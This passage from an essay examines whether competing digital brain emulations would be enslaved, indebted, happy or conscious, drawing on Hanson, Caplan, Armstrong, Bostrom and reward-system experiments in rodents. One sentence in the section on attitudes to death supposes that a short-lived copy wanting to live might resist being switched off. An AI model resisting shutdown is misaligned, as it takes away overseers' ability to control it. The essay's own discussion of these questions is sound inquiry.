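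At the end of the shift, each of the thousand copies would remember resting and could truthfully report that half of its last 16 hours had been free time. Their reports would add up to 8,000 hours of rest, although only eight took place. Someone who relied on a survey of these workers would greatly overstate how much of the economy's time is spent on leisure. Hanson relies on such memories when he argues in the *Introduction* that most emulations, even those about to end, would remember plenty of recent leisure and would think it good to be an emulation.

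Remembered rest might make a copy's work feel better than ours usually does. Spokane Public Radio's *What Science Says About Taking a Great Vacation* (2016) describes a German study in which schoolteachers were more engaged and less burnt out after a holiday, though the effect faded. A copy that ends after eight hours would not last long enough for the effect to fade. But this benefit occurs during the working hours, so crediting the copy with both pleasanter work and another eight hours of rest would count it twice.

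A copy might object that the morning off is part of its own past, just as yesterday is part of anyone's. That is reasonable when judging whether its whole life went well. But by the same reasoning, every bad memory would also count a thousand times, including those from the hard-working youth that Hanson expects emulations to remember. Memories are also not very accurate. The Association for Psychological Science reports research in which people remembered holidays as better than they had been. To measure how much rest the economy contains, we should count eight hours.

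### Leaving, dying and rebelling

A landlord who took too much from his tenants risked having fewer workers for the harvest, because they could move away, fall ill, die or revolt. Each of these limits is weaker for a digital worker.

Leaving a job is hard for a copy that runs for only an hour, and a longer-lived worker that leaves still has to pay for hardware. Hanson says it can run more slowly. In an example from Slate Star Codex, running an emulation at normal speed costs 100 dollars a year. One with savings of 10 dollars could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year and pay for it forever out of 1 percent interest. This would let it live without working, but it would experience fewer than nine hours in each calendar year. It would need a century to live through the 36 or so days that the same 10 dollars would have bought at normal speed, and it would depend on nobody destroying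 the data centre in the meantime.

The fact that workers could die protected them only where they were expensive to replace. In his review of the history of slavery, *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson found that owners with a short-term outlook often worked people to death and relied on war to supply more. Owners in the American South had a stronger interest in keeping slaves alive because the law had ended imports. Replacing an emulation costs even less than replacing a captive did, because the firm can restart it from the last save. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations have a right to suicide, but an employer could still run the backup unless the right also covers the backup.

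Backups would also let a firm go back to a younger version of a mind that work had damaged. Hanson expects minds to need this after a few centuries of experience, when they lose their flexibility. He suggests in the *Introduction* that managers might also restore an earlier version of an emulation who became depressed or lovesick, instead of trying to cure it. This might cut short some suffering, but managers would have less reason to avoid causing breakdowns if they could easily undo them.

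Rebels would have unusual trouble recruiting. *The Age of Em* describes emulations who agree to enter occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, so anyone invited to join an uprising would suspect a loyalty test and probably refuse. But a copy family would have bargaining power that few peasants had, because millions of its members would share one reputation and nearly the same interests. A family that supplied a whole trade could strike and halt it until another family learned the work.

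### Starting in debt, ending when obsolete

A digital worker may owe money from its first moment. A copy of the contract lawyer, for example, may have to repay a loan for its hardware, whereas human children usually don't have to repay their parents for the cost of raising them.

Suppose an emulation costs 10 a day to run and could earn 12 by working around the clock. Without debts, it would have four hours a day to itself, for sleep and everything else. If it also has to pay 1.50 a day on a loan that its maker took out to train it, it has one hour left. If wages then fall by 5 percent, it can earn at most 11.40 a day, which doesn't cover its costs of 11.50.

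Hanson calls a copy "evicted" when it runs out of money and loses its brain and body. He expects selection to favour people who don't much mind this and think of it like forgetting a party because they were too drunk. He also suggests that lenders could refuse credit to an upload if any copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. This would make loans cheaper and give a copy's relatives a reason to keep it working.

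A copy can pay all its debts and still cease to exist when its skills go out of date. In *Ems Like Alters?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats his 2008 forecast of millions of cheap copies, each evicted when its training becomes obsolete, and adds that "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well." He compares the copies to the personalities of a patient with multiple personality disorder. These personalities seem fully human to him, yet he says that clinicians routinely try to eliminate them and the public accepts this.

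The comparison with a forgotten party works well for a copy that has existed for an hour, since the original keeps everything except that hour's memories, but badly for one that has worked for 20 years and made its own friends. *Superintelligence 18*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that switching off a copy is, in a sense, killing a person. An old farmer could at least hope that his children would feed him once he could no longer work, whereas an obsolete copy would need savings for a slow retirement or a family willing to pay for one.

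### Stolen copies

According to the *Introduction*, emulations would worry less about the end of one copy than about "mind theft", in which someone steals a saved mind and runs it in secret. This is because a thief needs only one copy, and a family that keeps 10 million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a year, should expect ten thefts a year.

The thief still has to pay for hardware, so he would gain little from stealing a worker whose wage barely covers its running cost. He would gain much more from stealing a specialist, because he would not have to pay for the training. In the earlier example, a trade with room for 100 workers paid each of them 21,000 a year, of which 20,000 repaid the cost of training. A thief could keep that 20,000. Someone who stole a worker only to torture it would not need to make a profit.

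Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads worried about theft might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone breaks in, rather than travel as data. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, he points to operating systems that can be mathematically proven secure. Caplan disagreed that well-designed computers would be safe from theft. A security proof can rule out certain software faults, but it doesn't stop an employee with access to the saved copies from taking a bribe.

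### Would emulations be slaves?

Caplan thinks that most emulations would be slaves from the start, so owners wouldn't need to steal anyone. He argues that people would not regard emulations as human, and that the law would follow public feeling. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieved, and hold all later copies to that standard under threat of torture. Owners could also choose docile people to copy, so they would have little to fear from a revolt. Caplan calls this a great outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

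In his reply, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson describes several ways to control a worker. An owner can control everything a worker does and enforce his orders with pain, as on plantations and galleys. He can leave skilled slaves some discretion and part of their earnings, with which they may eventually buy their freedom. He can also treat the worker as a debtor who is otherwise free to choose a job and a home, or ransom the worker to friends or relatives. Because Hanson thinks threats work badly in complex jobs, he expects a debt to bring the owner about as much as total control in most of those jobs.

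He also points out, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect others to treat emulations as human or be killed against their will. This is a fair answer to Caplan's picture of the first generation, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because a volunteer's expectations don't bind whoever holds the file after the emulation has had a century of experience.

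The historical evidence is less helpful than Hanson hoped. He wrote that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) called some of the claims in his review wrong and others disputable. In the 1860 census, slaves made up about a third of the population of the American slave states. Hanson also admits that we can learn little about copies from past proportions. If the law allowed slavery and an owner enslaved one productive emulation, its copies could fill every job in which slavery paid.

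Slave owners would have to pay for supervision. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that a human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four of their years, about as often as the owners of sailing ships saw crews on the longest voyages. Overseers running at the workers' speed would solve this, but they would need hardware too. When the running cost is 99 percent of the wage, an owner gains at most 1 percent of a wage from each slave, so one overseer for every 100 workers would use up the entire gain.

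This supports Hanson's claim that slavery would offer little profit, but it conflicts with his 12-hour working day. A worker with 12 free hours a day earns twice its hourly running cost for each hour of work. If it needs only eight or nine of those free hours for sleep and breaks, an owner could make it work the other three or four. Slavery is unprofitable only where free workers already have almost no free time beyond what they need to stay productive.

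### Comfort without leisure

Hanson sometimes defends low wages by pointing out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, and that a billion still do. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked whether this would console a middle-class parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage, and it surely wouldn't. Hanson's much better argument is that poverty would no longer involve most of the things that made it miserable.

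A poor farmer could lose a child to fever or go hungry after a bad harvest, and he worked in cold and mud with whatever injuries he had. A worker in a virtual office doesn't need food and has no body to injure. The *Introduction* describes virtual worlds free of intense hunger, cold, grime, illness and pain, where emulations never have to clean, eat or take medicine but may do so if they like. The emulations would be beautiful and could live as long as their civilisation did. Hanson says in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* that their surroundings would look very luxurious to us.

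Comforts of this kind don't depend on free time. A worker with 14 minutes of leisure a day can still spend the rest of the day in a sunlit room with a view of the sea, without a headache. The room costs little per worker because millions can use the same design. Many peasants would have given up their holidays to be rid of toothache and the fear of famine. On material comfort alone, Hanson's emulation could be better off than any farmer in history, and in some ways than rich people now.

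Some pleasures would stay expensive, even if an emulation could have a simulated palace for almost nothing. *The Age of Em* notes that simulated characters with real intelligence would usually cost too much, since each would need about as much hardware as a worker. Friends who meet to talk give up time that each could have sold, so an emulation might rarely be able to afford a dinner party.

Freedom from pain also depends on who controls the simulation. An emulated brain still contains the circuits that produce pain and hunger, and an owner who shared Caplan's view of threats could switch them on. Grief, boredom and loneliness don't need a body, and removing them would mean changing the mind itself or going back to an earlier copy.

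A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* objected more generally that comforts would last only if they didn't distract from work, because emulations that cared about them would lose out to indifferent ones that gave their whole minds to the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting but said they could still be luxurious. He is right about a pleasant room that costs nothing and takes no attention, since competition gives nobody a reason to remove it. But when the running cost is 99 percent of the wage, scenery that adds 1 percent to the hardware bill uses up nearly all of the 14 free minutes, and so does a view that slows the worker by 1 percent.

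## Whether competition selects for happiness or only for willingness to work

Unlike the view from a virtual office, a worker's feelings affect the work. They help to make a person start a task and stick with it, so an employer who keeps the most productive copies is also choosing among feelings, whether or not he cares about them. Some writers infer that competition would fill the economy with people who love their jobs. The argument against them has three premises:

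1. Employers and investors make more of the copies that produce the most for their cost.
2. A worker's output depends on how motivated it is.
3. Motivation can come from enjoyment, but it can also come from fear, a sense of duty, or a craving that brings no pleasure.

If all three are true, competition doesn't by itself keep workers' welfare above the zero level. But most workers might still be delighted with their lives, and anyone who thinks they would be miserable also has to explain why miserable workers would do more work for the same money.

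### Choosing whom to copy

Employers who ignored the first premise would lose business to employers who didn't. Hanson expected selection to work much faster on uploads than on ordinary people, partly because copying passes on values reliably. A copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas a child gets half its genes from each parent and picks up ideas from other people. The population would soon have the values of the few early uploads who would accept the lowest wages. After that, values could change only as fast as people change with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

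Investors who lend money to new copies could speed up this selection. They want to be repaid, so Hanson thought they would look for able people with "the most extreme and pliable values". A copy with extreme values might accept a wage that most people would refuse, and one with pliable values could get used to almost any job.

He also saw that a saved mind is well suited to experiments. A firm that wants to know whether praise or threats get more out of an accountant can start two copies from the same saved state, try one method on each and compare their output, without needing to know how either copy feels. If it starts 100 copies every Monday, treats each a little differently and makes the next batch from the most productive one, it will have tried 5,200 variations in a year. If each week's choice raises output by only 1 percent, output will be up by about two thirds by the end of the year.

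Hanson also considered cruder methods, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or even torture. He didn't advocate such experiments, but thought somebody would probably run them if they worked. He hoped they would be unnecessary because human values already vary so much. He noted that identical twins who live together differ from each other more than twins reared apart, and guessed that an upload with a million copies would try even harder to be different.

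An employer choosing whom to copy can only get combinations of traits that somebody already has. Evolution can separate two traits as new combinations arise over thousands of generations, but exact copying produces no new combinations. Until somebody learns to edit minds, a hospital that wants the best surgeon has to copy the whole person. If she loves choral music and can't cope without her friends, her copies will be the same. Some human pleasures might therefore survive because nobody can remove them without damaging something useful.

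Still, the people chosen could be very unusual. In Econlib's *What's Wrong in The Age of Em* (2016), Caplan asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. Hanson often infers how emulations would behave from how humans typically behave, and Caplan objects that a tiny hand-picked group needn't be typical. This is a good objection, but it also applies to gloomy predictions. Most of us would hate to work all day for bare upkeep, but we can't infer much from that about people chosen because they don't mind.

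### Wanting and liking

The third premise matters most. Fear may be a poor motive for skilled work, if Hanson is right about threats. Duty is a more plausible motive, since conscientious people finish many tasks they don't enjoy. But the best evidence that motivation can be separate from enjoyment comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, who distinguish "wanting", which makes an animal pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it.

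Berridge measures liking by watching faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In a 1989 study, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy the cells that supply much of a rat's brain with dopamine, a chemical that many scientists then thought produced pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. Yet when sugar solution reached their mouths, they licked their lips much as healthy rats do. They still seemed to like food but no longer wanted it enough to eat.

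Susana Peciña, Barbara Cagniard, Berridge and other colleagues tried the reverse in 2003. They trained mutant mice with about 70 percent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between brain cells to run down a runway for a sweet reward. The mutants left the starting box sooner, learned in fewer trials, paused less often and were harder to distract. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the mutants showed no more signs of pleasure than ordinary mice. An employer choosing workers by their performance on the runway would have picked the mutants, and might easily have assumed that they enjoyed the work more.

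In a more disturbing 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat touched a rod that gave painful electric shocks. Ordinary rats learn to avoid such a rod, but the stimulated rats kept going back and shocking themselves.

Suppose three lawyers draft contracts equally well. Anna enjoys the work and will do it for 5 percent more than her running cost. Ben dislikes it, and needs so many free hours to recover that he asks for 50 percent more. Clara gets no pleasure from drafting but feels an urge to get on with the next clause, and she also asks for 5 percent. Competition eliminates Ben, which is a reason to expect happier workers, since it removes people who suffer from the work and charge more because of it. But Anna has no competitive advantage over Clara, because both ask for the same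 markup, start early, turn down holidays and agree to be copied.

Berridge's results don't show that workers like Clara would be common. The mutant mice worked harder for sugar but apparently enjoyed it about as much as other mice did, so they still got some pleasure from it. Lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of what a rat feels. And in healthy people wanting and liking usually go together, so an employer who chose eager workers from the general population would probably get many who enjoyed the work. Wanting and liking diverged most clearly when researchers interfered with the brain, as a firm could do if it were free to modify saved minds and rerun them.

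### Whether consent would protect the copies

The three premises leave out the worker's own choice. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to be copied only if she expects the copy to find life worth living. The copy starts with her values, so it will probably agree with her, at least at first. Hanson compares large families of copies to parents who accept the expense of children. In his view, the families' choice shows that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, so the poverty of each copy isn't bad from the family's own point of view.

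This would rule out some terrible lives, but it is easy to get around. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that some people would agree to be copied with hardly any assurance about what happens to the copy, because they are egoists who don't identify with it. He thinks there are already many such people. They don't have to be cruel, since they wouldn't see the copy's life as their concern.

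Competition also multiplies honest mistakes about how good a copy's life would be. If 1,000 people guess how good that life would be at a certain wage, some will guess too high and others too low. The optimists agree to be copied and the pessimists refuse, so most of the copies come from people who guessed too high. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The copies would discover the mistake after they had started work, perhaps with a loan to repay.

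### Armstrong's unhappy uploads

In July 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a LessWrong post about the mass death of "unhappy life-loving uploads". He argued that uploads that don't want to live would die out, and that competition among the rest would favour those willing to work for an expected wage just high enough to survive on. Actual pay would vary, and if about half of the jobs paid slightly less than expected, about half of the uploads would be unable to cover their costs and would die, although they wanted to live. An upload that charged extra to pay for insurance would lose the job to one that didn't.

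If each job literally kills half the workers who take it, only about one in 1,000 survives ten jobs. The number of workers needn't fall, because firms can replace each worker who dies with a new copy.

The insurance argument seems hasty. Insurance pays out in bad weeks what it collects in good ones, so over time it costs a worker little more than the insurer's expenses. A lender that lends to 1,000 workers could support one of them through a bad week, and would want to if that worker had learned something useful since the last save.

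But insurance can't do much when an entire trade loses its income at once. *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes an economy in which firms train new workers at very high speed and change the training whenever the market shifts a little. Each improved version displaces all the copies of the previous one. Armstrong's argument is much stronger here, because the shortfall is permanent and affects every copy in the trade at once.

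Hanson told Armstrong that almost any competitive world contains a lot of "death" if we use the word broadly enough, but that this hardly implies that individuals would often feel terror, which depends much more on their psychology and how they think about ending. He also suspected Armstrong of thinking that most past lives weren't worth living, and of wanting to stop change so that people like himself would stay in charge. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred better past lives to more of them. He would welcome a future without mathematicians, men, white people or any copy of himself if that would avoid the Malthusian scenario. He wanted to avoid a world full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain.

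When someone else asked Hanson to compare his forecast with life now, he said that emulations would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway, which sounded good to him. But Armstrong was questioning, among other things, whether those lives would be worth living. An upload's determination to stay alive is evidence that it wants to live, but it could want that without enjoying its life much.

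Armstrong and Hanson also disagree about which attitudes to death selection will favour. Armstrong expects it to favour uploads that want to live, while Hanson expects it to favour those that hardly mind losing a copy. Both could be right about different jobs. A worker that has to earn its hardware fees for 20 years may do better if it badly wants to go on living. The same desire would distract a copy that exists for one hour, and might tempt it to resist being switched off. The danger is greatest when a firm uses a mind suited to the long job for the short one, as it might if only one person had the right skill.

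### How much suffering selection produces

Animals have been under harsher selection than any worker, so it would help to know whether evolution tends to produce more suffering or more enjoyment. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng treated feelings as rewards and punishments that make an animal try to survive and breed, and assumed that they use up energy. Since most animals in many species die before they breed, failure is far more common than success. Ng concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature.

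In *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in Ng's earlier model. Once they corrected it, the model no longer showed whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

A simplified version shows why. For each animal that succeeds, *n* animals fail. Success brings enjoyment *E* and failure brings suffering *S*. What makes an animal try is the gap between the two outcomes, *E* + *S*, so evolution needs a gap of a certain size but doesn't care where the neutral point falls inside it. A feeling of strength *x* costs *x^p* units of energy, where *p* is greater than 1, so strong feelings are disproportionately expensive. Evolution keeps the gap fixed and makes this total as small as possible:

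*E^p + n S^p*

The cheapest arrangement is

*E = n^(1/(p − 1)) S*

and the balance of welfare across all the animals is *E − nS*. With nine failures for every success and a gap of 10, the results are as follows.

| Cost exponent *p* | Enjoyment in each success | Suffering in each failure | Balance across ten animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.9 | 0.1 | +8.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −15 |

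Because failure is common, making each failure mildly unpleasant and the rare success wonderful takes fewer resources than the reverse. Whether the wonderful moments outweigh all the mild unpleasantness depends on how steeply the resources a feeling requires rise with its strength, which nobody knows. Groff and Ng found that a higher failure rate could make average welfare better or worse, depending on the species. In their illustration, the balance leaned further towards suffering for animals with more intense experiences.

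A digital worker who does routine jobs is in the opposite position, since most of its tasks succeed. With nine successes for every failure, the same formula gives +15 when *p* is 3 and −8.8 when *p* is 1.5. So even if we learned that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, we couldn't assume the same of workers, because the cost curve that produces net suffering in the animals would produce net enjoyment in the workers.

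Picturing particular workers' lives does not settle whether they would be happy. *The unproven and unprovable case for net wild animal suffering*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that picturing animals' lives this way lets people dwell on the obviously bad parts. Totaling up an animal's life would require deciding how many hours of eating grass make up for five minutes of being eaten alive. Judging a copied worker's life by picturing an endless shift at a desk, or a series of absorbing problems in a beautiful office, requires the same kind of guesswork.

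Ng's approach also doesn't fit emulations very well. A computer that updates every simulated cell at every step uses about the same energy whether the brain is ecstatic or in despair. An employer cares instead about the hours a worker loses to brooding or daydreaming, and the damage that months of strain do to its judgement.

### Whether joy costs more than pain

Energy could matter again for minds designed from scratch. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient, meaning whether the same amount of energy could produce as much of one as the other. People often feel that the worst agony is worse than the greatest pleasure is good, which might suggest that suffering is easier to produce.

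Shulman attributed the imbalance between pain and pleasure to how animals breed. A predator can cost an animal all its future offspring in a few seconds, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making injury hurt more than any one success could please. If he is right, a designer who doesn't face the same problem has no reason to copy the imbalance, and pleasure might take as few resources to produce as pain.

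A digital worker with a backup can be restored after damage, so a designer has no practical use for agony as a warning. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue more generally in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that assumptions about human nature, including how much joy a mind can feel, needn't hold for digital minds. Emulations, however, start with the human system for pain.

### The case for happy workers

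Hanson expects people's descendants to adapt to lives near subsistence and find joy in them. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks readers to judge the new era by what its residents would enjoy and take pride in. He says he can't confidently call readers wrong if they still want to disown their descendants after studying the details.

Adaptation of this kind is more likely if happiness makes people work better, which psychologists call the "happy productive worker" thesis. 1News' *Workmates dragging the chain* (2025) reports research at Massey University in which the happiest employees were 3.4 times more likely to be among the most innovative, and 2.4 times more likely to be among those who most helped their co-workers. Figures like these can't establish which causes which, since people may be happy because their work is going well.

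*Happiness and Productivity* (2015), by the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi, avoids this problem by using an experiment. The economists paid volunteers for each set of two-digit numbers they added up correctly. Some volunteers, chosen at random, first watched a comedy clip or, in another version, received chocolate, fruit and drinks. Those the researchers cheered up were about 12 percent more productive. The team also found that people who had recently had a bereavement or serious illness in the family tended to be less happy and less productive.

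PhilipR, a contributor to the Manager Tools forum, points out that random assignment rules out the possibility that more productive people ended up in the happier group. He also warns that comedy and piecework are narrow stand-ins for happiness and real office work.

A six-month Oxford study published in 2019 adds evidence from a real workplace. It found that happy employees were 13 percent more productive, 1News reports. Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed call-centre sales staff at British Telecom, who rated their mood every week. To separate cause from effect, they compared weeks of good and bad local weather, which changed how the staff felt. Happier staff made more calls an hour and turned more of them into sales, but they didn't take fewer breaks or miss fewer days.

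A gain of 12 percent would be enormous in an economy where the running cost is 99 percent of the wage, since an owner who enslaved the worker would gain only the remaining 1 percent. Copying might also make the gain permanent. People tire of jokes and get used to chocolate, but a firm could save a copy of a worker just after the comedy clip and start every shift from that copy.

These experiments compare people in a good mood with similar people in an ordinary mood, so they don't show that a worker whose life is good overall produces more than one whose life is bad. A wretched worker who got a small treat each morning might also speed up. Employers of copies would need to know how long the effect lasts and whether it differs between occupations. Fang and Veenhoven (2023) set out to answer these questions, among others, in a review of the research.

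Selection among people gives a better reason for optimism. In a 2001 review, Timothy Judge, Carl Thoresen and colleagues combined 312 samples of workers and estimated a correlation of about 0.3 between job satisfaction and job performance. The correlation is modest, but the selection would be extreme. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve and employers copied only the 800 most productive of 8 billion people. Those 800 would average about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity and, given the correlation of 0.3, about 1.6 above it in job satisfaction. A typical one would be happier at work than roughly 95 percent of people.

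The exact figure is unreliable, because nobody has measured the correlation among people that unusual. Some of the correlation also comes from successful workers enjoying their pay and status, and a copy at subsistence would have very little pay to enjoy. Even so, an employer who chose among unmodified people would have to make a deliberate effort to end up with miserable ones.

### All work and no fun

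Bostrom fears a much bleaker outcome, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Workers remain conscious, but the fittest might be those who spend all their time on dull, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the handicap, and wit or dancing may have been a similar sign among our ancestors. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads don't need because they reproduce by copying. Employers could have an auditor inspect a worker's mind to learn its qualities, much as lenders now prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And some displays aren't worth keeping, such as the contests in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of north-western America, publicly destroyed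 vast amounts of wealth.

His later book, *Superintelligence*, asks whether maximally efficient work would be fun. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he considers how people feel about work now, the probable selection of people who like it, the absence of present troubles such as injury, and surveys around the world in which people mostly call themselves fairly happy. But he thinks these matter less than how easily an emulation's mood could be adjusted with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The owners of capital would then choose whichever mood made workers most productive, and pleasant surroundings would be little evidence of how a worker felt.

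Nobody knows which mood makes workers most productive. Moderate happiness seems to have been useful to humans in the past, which is some reason to expect it to be useful again. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular, in which case humans could be happier than efficient work requires. Cheerful workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas, while an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might suit most jobs better. He says only that we can't rule this out. To show how bad it could be, he imagines someone gasping for breath on a steep treadmill, whose next break will be her death in 49 years.

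The experiment by Oswald, Proto and Sgroi is weak evidence against the idea that gloom suits dull jobs. Adding up numbers is dull and error-prone, and cheerful people did more of it correctly. But the volunteers worked for minutes rather than years, and the researchers did not try to find the most productive state a human brain can be in. A firm that could adjust moods and rerun the same accountant thousands of times would search for that state, far outside the range of moods that a comedy clip can produce.

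The evidence therefore suggests that unmodified emulations would mostly like their work. It gives much less guidance once firms can edit minds or design them from scratch, because the new minds need not share the human link between enjoying a task and doing it well. If a joyful design and a joyless one were equally productive, competition wouldn't favour either. A builder who cared even slightly about the workers' happiness could pick the joyful design without losing productivity, but one who never thought about it might build millions of workers like Clara.

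## Whether the workers would be human-like and conscious

A builder who never thought about happiness might also produce workers that feel nothing. A being is conscious if it experiences things, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a shock, instead of merely reacting to them. A worker without consciousness can't have a bad life, however little it earns. The claim that digital workers would be better off not existing therefore holds only if the workers are conscious, and most people who find it convincing also assume that the workers would feel much as we would.

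### The Mindless Outsourcers

In his scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", Bostrom describes how an economy that begins with copied people could end with nobody in it. It starts like the contract lawyer's story, with some people uploading and making many copies of themselves.

Neuroscience improves until technicians can separate a single ability, such as arithmetic, from one uploaded mind and connect it to another. The module may need training before it can exchange signals with the parts around it. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the other modules and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between standards.

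Uploads then begin to rent mental functions. One stops doing arithmetic itself and buys time from a specialist firm whenever it does its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Some uploads, whom Bostrom compares to people who knit their own cardigans, may prefer to do everything themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

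Thin margins would make this pressure severe. Suppose a worker costs 1,000 a year to run and earns 1,010. Its arithmetic circuits take up 2 percent of its hardware and cost 20 a year, but it uses them only 1 percent of the time. Renting them for that time would cost 2 a year, even at ten times the rental firm's own cost. A worker that rents would cost 982 a year to run, so it could accept a wage of 990. A worker that keeps its own circuits couldn't pay for its hardware at that wage.

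The saving vanishes if connecting the module costs more than 18 a year. The economist Ronald Coase gave a similar explanation for why firms exist. A company does a job itself when finding and supervising an outside supplier would cost more than it saved. Bostrom admits that similar costs might keep whole minds from being replaced by modules. If the mathematics module has to fit the language module, and both have to fit the executive module, the most efficient unit might be about as large as a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send each other signals at high bandwidth.

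The modules together might not form a conscious being. Bostrom notes that people don't usually think a corporation has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon wrongs anyone by removing a diseased piece of brain. An economy made up entirely of such things, larger or smaller than a mind, could be far richer than ours and contain no one whose welfare matters, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". He wouldn't object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious.

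The final step, from outsourcing mental functions to losing consciousness, is the weakest. People who rely on calculators are as conscious as anyone else, so the market would have to remove more than arithmetic. It would have to remove whatever produces consciousness. The comparison with a corporation is also loose, since employees exchange a few words a minute, while modules might exchange signals as quickly as the parts of one brain do. A cluster of modules could therefore be conscious even if a company isn't. Bostrom claims only that we can't rule the scenario out, and his argument supports that.

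### How much competition would remove

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, is more confident. In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), he argues that harsh Malthusian competition and the ability to edit minds must together remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. He thinks Bostrom worries that consciousness would disappear too, and quotes the phrase "A Disneyland with no children" from *Superintelligence*, which describes a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit.

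Alexander then imagines that agents that give up income for a principle die out, until the only ones left do exactly what the market requires. In the version he finds most vivid, the agents are tiny, very fast and act almost entirely on reflex. An outsider would see a region of space that seemed to follow strange laws of physics. His one hope is that patterns might form in this mass of agents and start to reproduce, as life did on Earth, and perhaps evolve into creatures with lives like ours. He warns readers that the second half of the post should have been a science fiction story.

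Even the first half is overstated. A liking for friendship might take up very little of a mind and be hard to separate from abilities employers want, so competition might never remove it.

There might also be time to respond. The first emulations would be close copies of people, so they would presumably have whatever we value in ourselves, and each later edit would probably bring only a small gain. For example, if edited workers multiply 1 percent faster per generation and start out as one worker in a million, they need nearly 1,400 generations to equal the rest in number. Fast emulations could spend centuries of their own time debating what to do.

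But free entry could make the change much quicker. In the arithmetic example, the worker that rents is less than 2 percent cheaper to run, yet the others can't survive at the wage it will accept. A slow change doesn't help either if nobody notices it, and we can't identify the edit that removed a worker's consciousness if we can't tell from the outside whether the worker is conscious.

### Minds that are hard or easy to edit

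Bostrom and Alexander imagine extensive editing of the copied minds, but in *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that firms could make only modest tweaks. Engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it would struggle to redesign it. A brain's parts also depend on each other, so a change that improves one ability may damage another, as often happens with old software. And the era Hanson was forecasting might last only a year or two, which leaves little time to develop better methods. His assumption also lets him apply what social scientists know about people, but that convenience isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

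The shortness of the era is a weak reason to expect the workers to stay human-like. A researcher running at 260 times human speed would experience 520 years in two calendar years and could test edits on saved minds at the same speed, so somebody might well learn to make more than small changes to them.

Predictions that the workers would be miserable depend on how easily minds can be edited. If editing is hard, the workers keep human pain, boredom and affection, so they can suffer, and evidence about people applies to them. But employers then have to choose among the minds of real people, and the most productive people tend to like their work. If editing is easy, owners could make workers content, miserable or unable to feel anything, and we could no longer judge how a worker feels by imagining ourselves in its place. A critic therefore can't argue both that workers would hate their lives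 because they are like us and that competition would make them quite unlike us. Hanson's optimism has the same problem, because he also relies on the workers being like us.

One way out of the dilemma is that crude edits to a mind might become possible long before good ones. Berridge and his colleagues made mice more eager to reach sugar, and rats more eager to touch a painful rod, without knowing how a brain produces feelings. A firm with similar methods could increase a worker's drive so that it kept working, while leaving its human capacity to suffer intact.

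A firm might also edit what a worker thinks of its own life. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn of "engineered consent to misery". They think we should try not to make a mind that will probably have a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist. This seems right, since a firm that can make a worker eager to work can probably also make it glad to exist.

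If emulations became very easy to edit, there might soon be none left in the workforce. Owners would delete whatever the job didn't need and rearrange the rest, until the worker was more like a designed AI with some parts taken from a brain than like any person.

### Brains mapped and simulated so far

Nobody can yet test how easy a human emulation would be to edit. The next table, based mainly on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far researchers have come with five animals.

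| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
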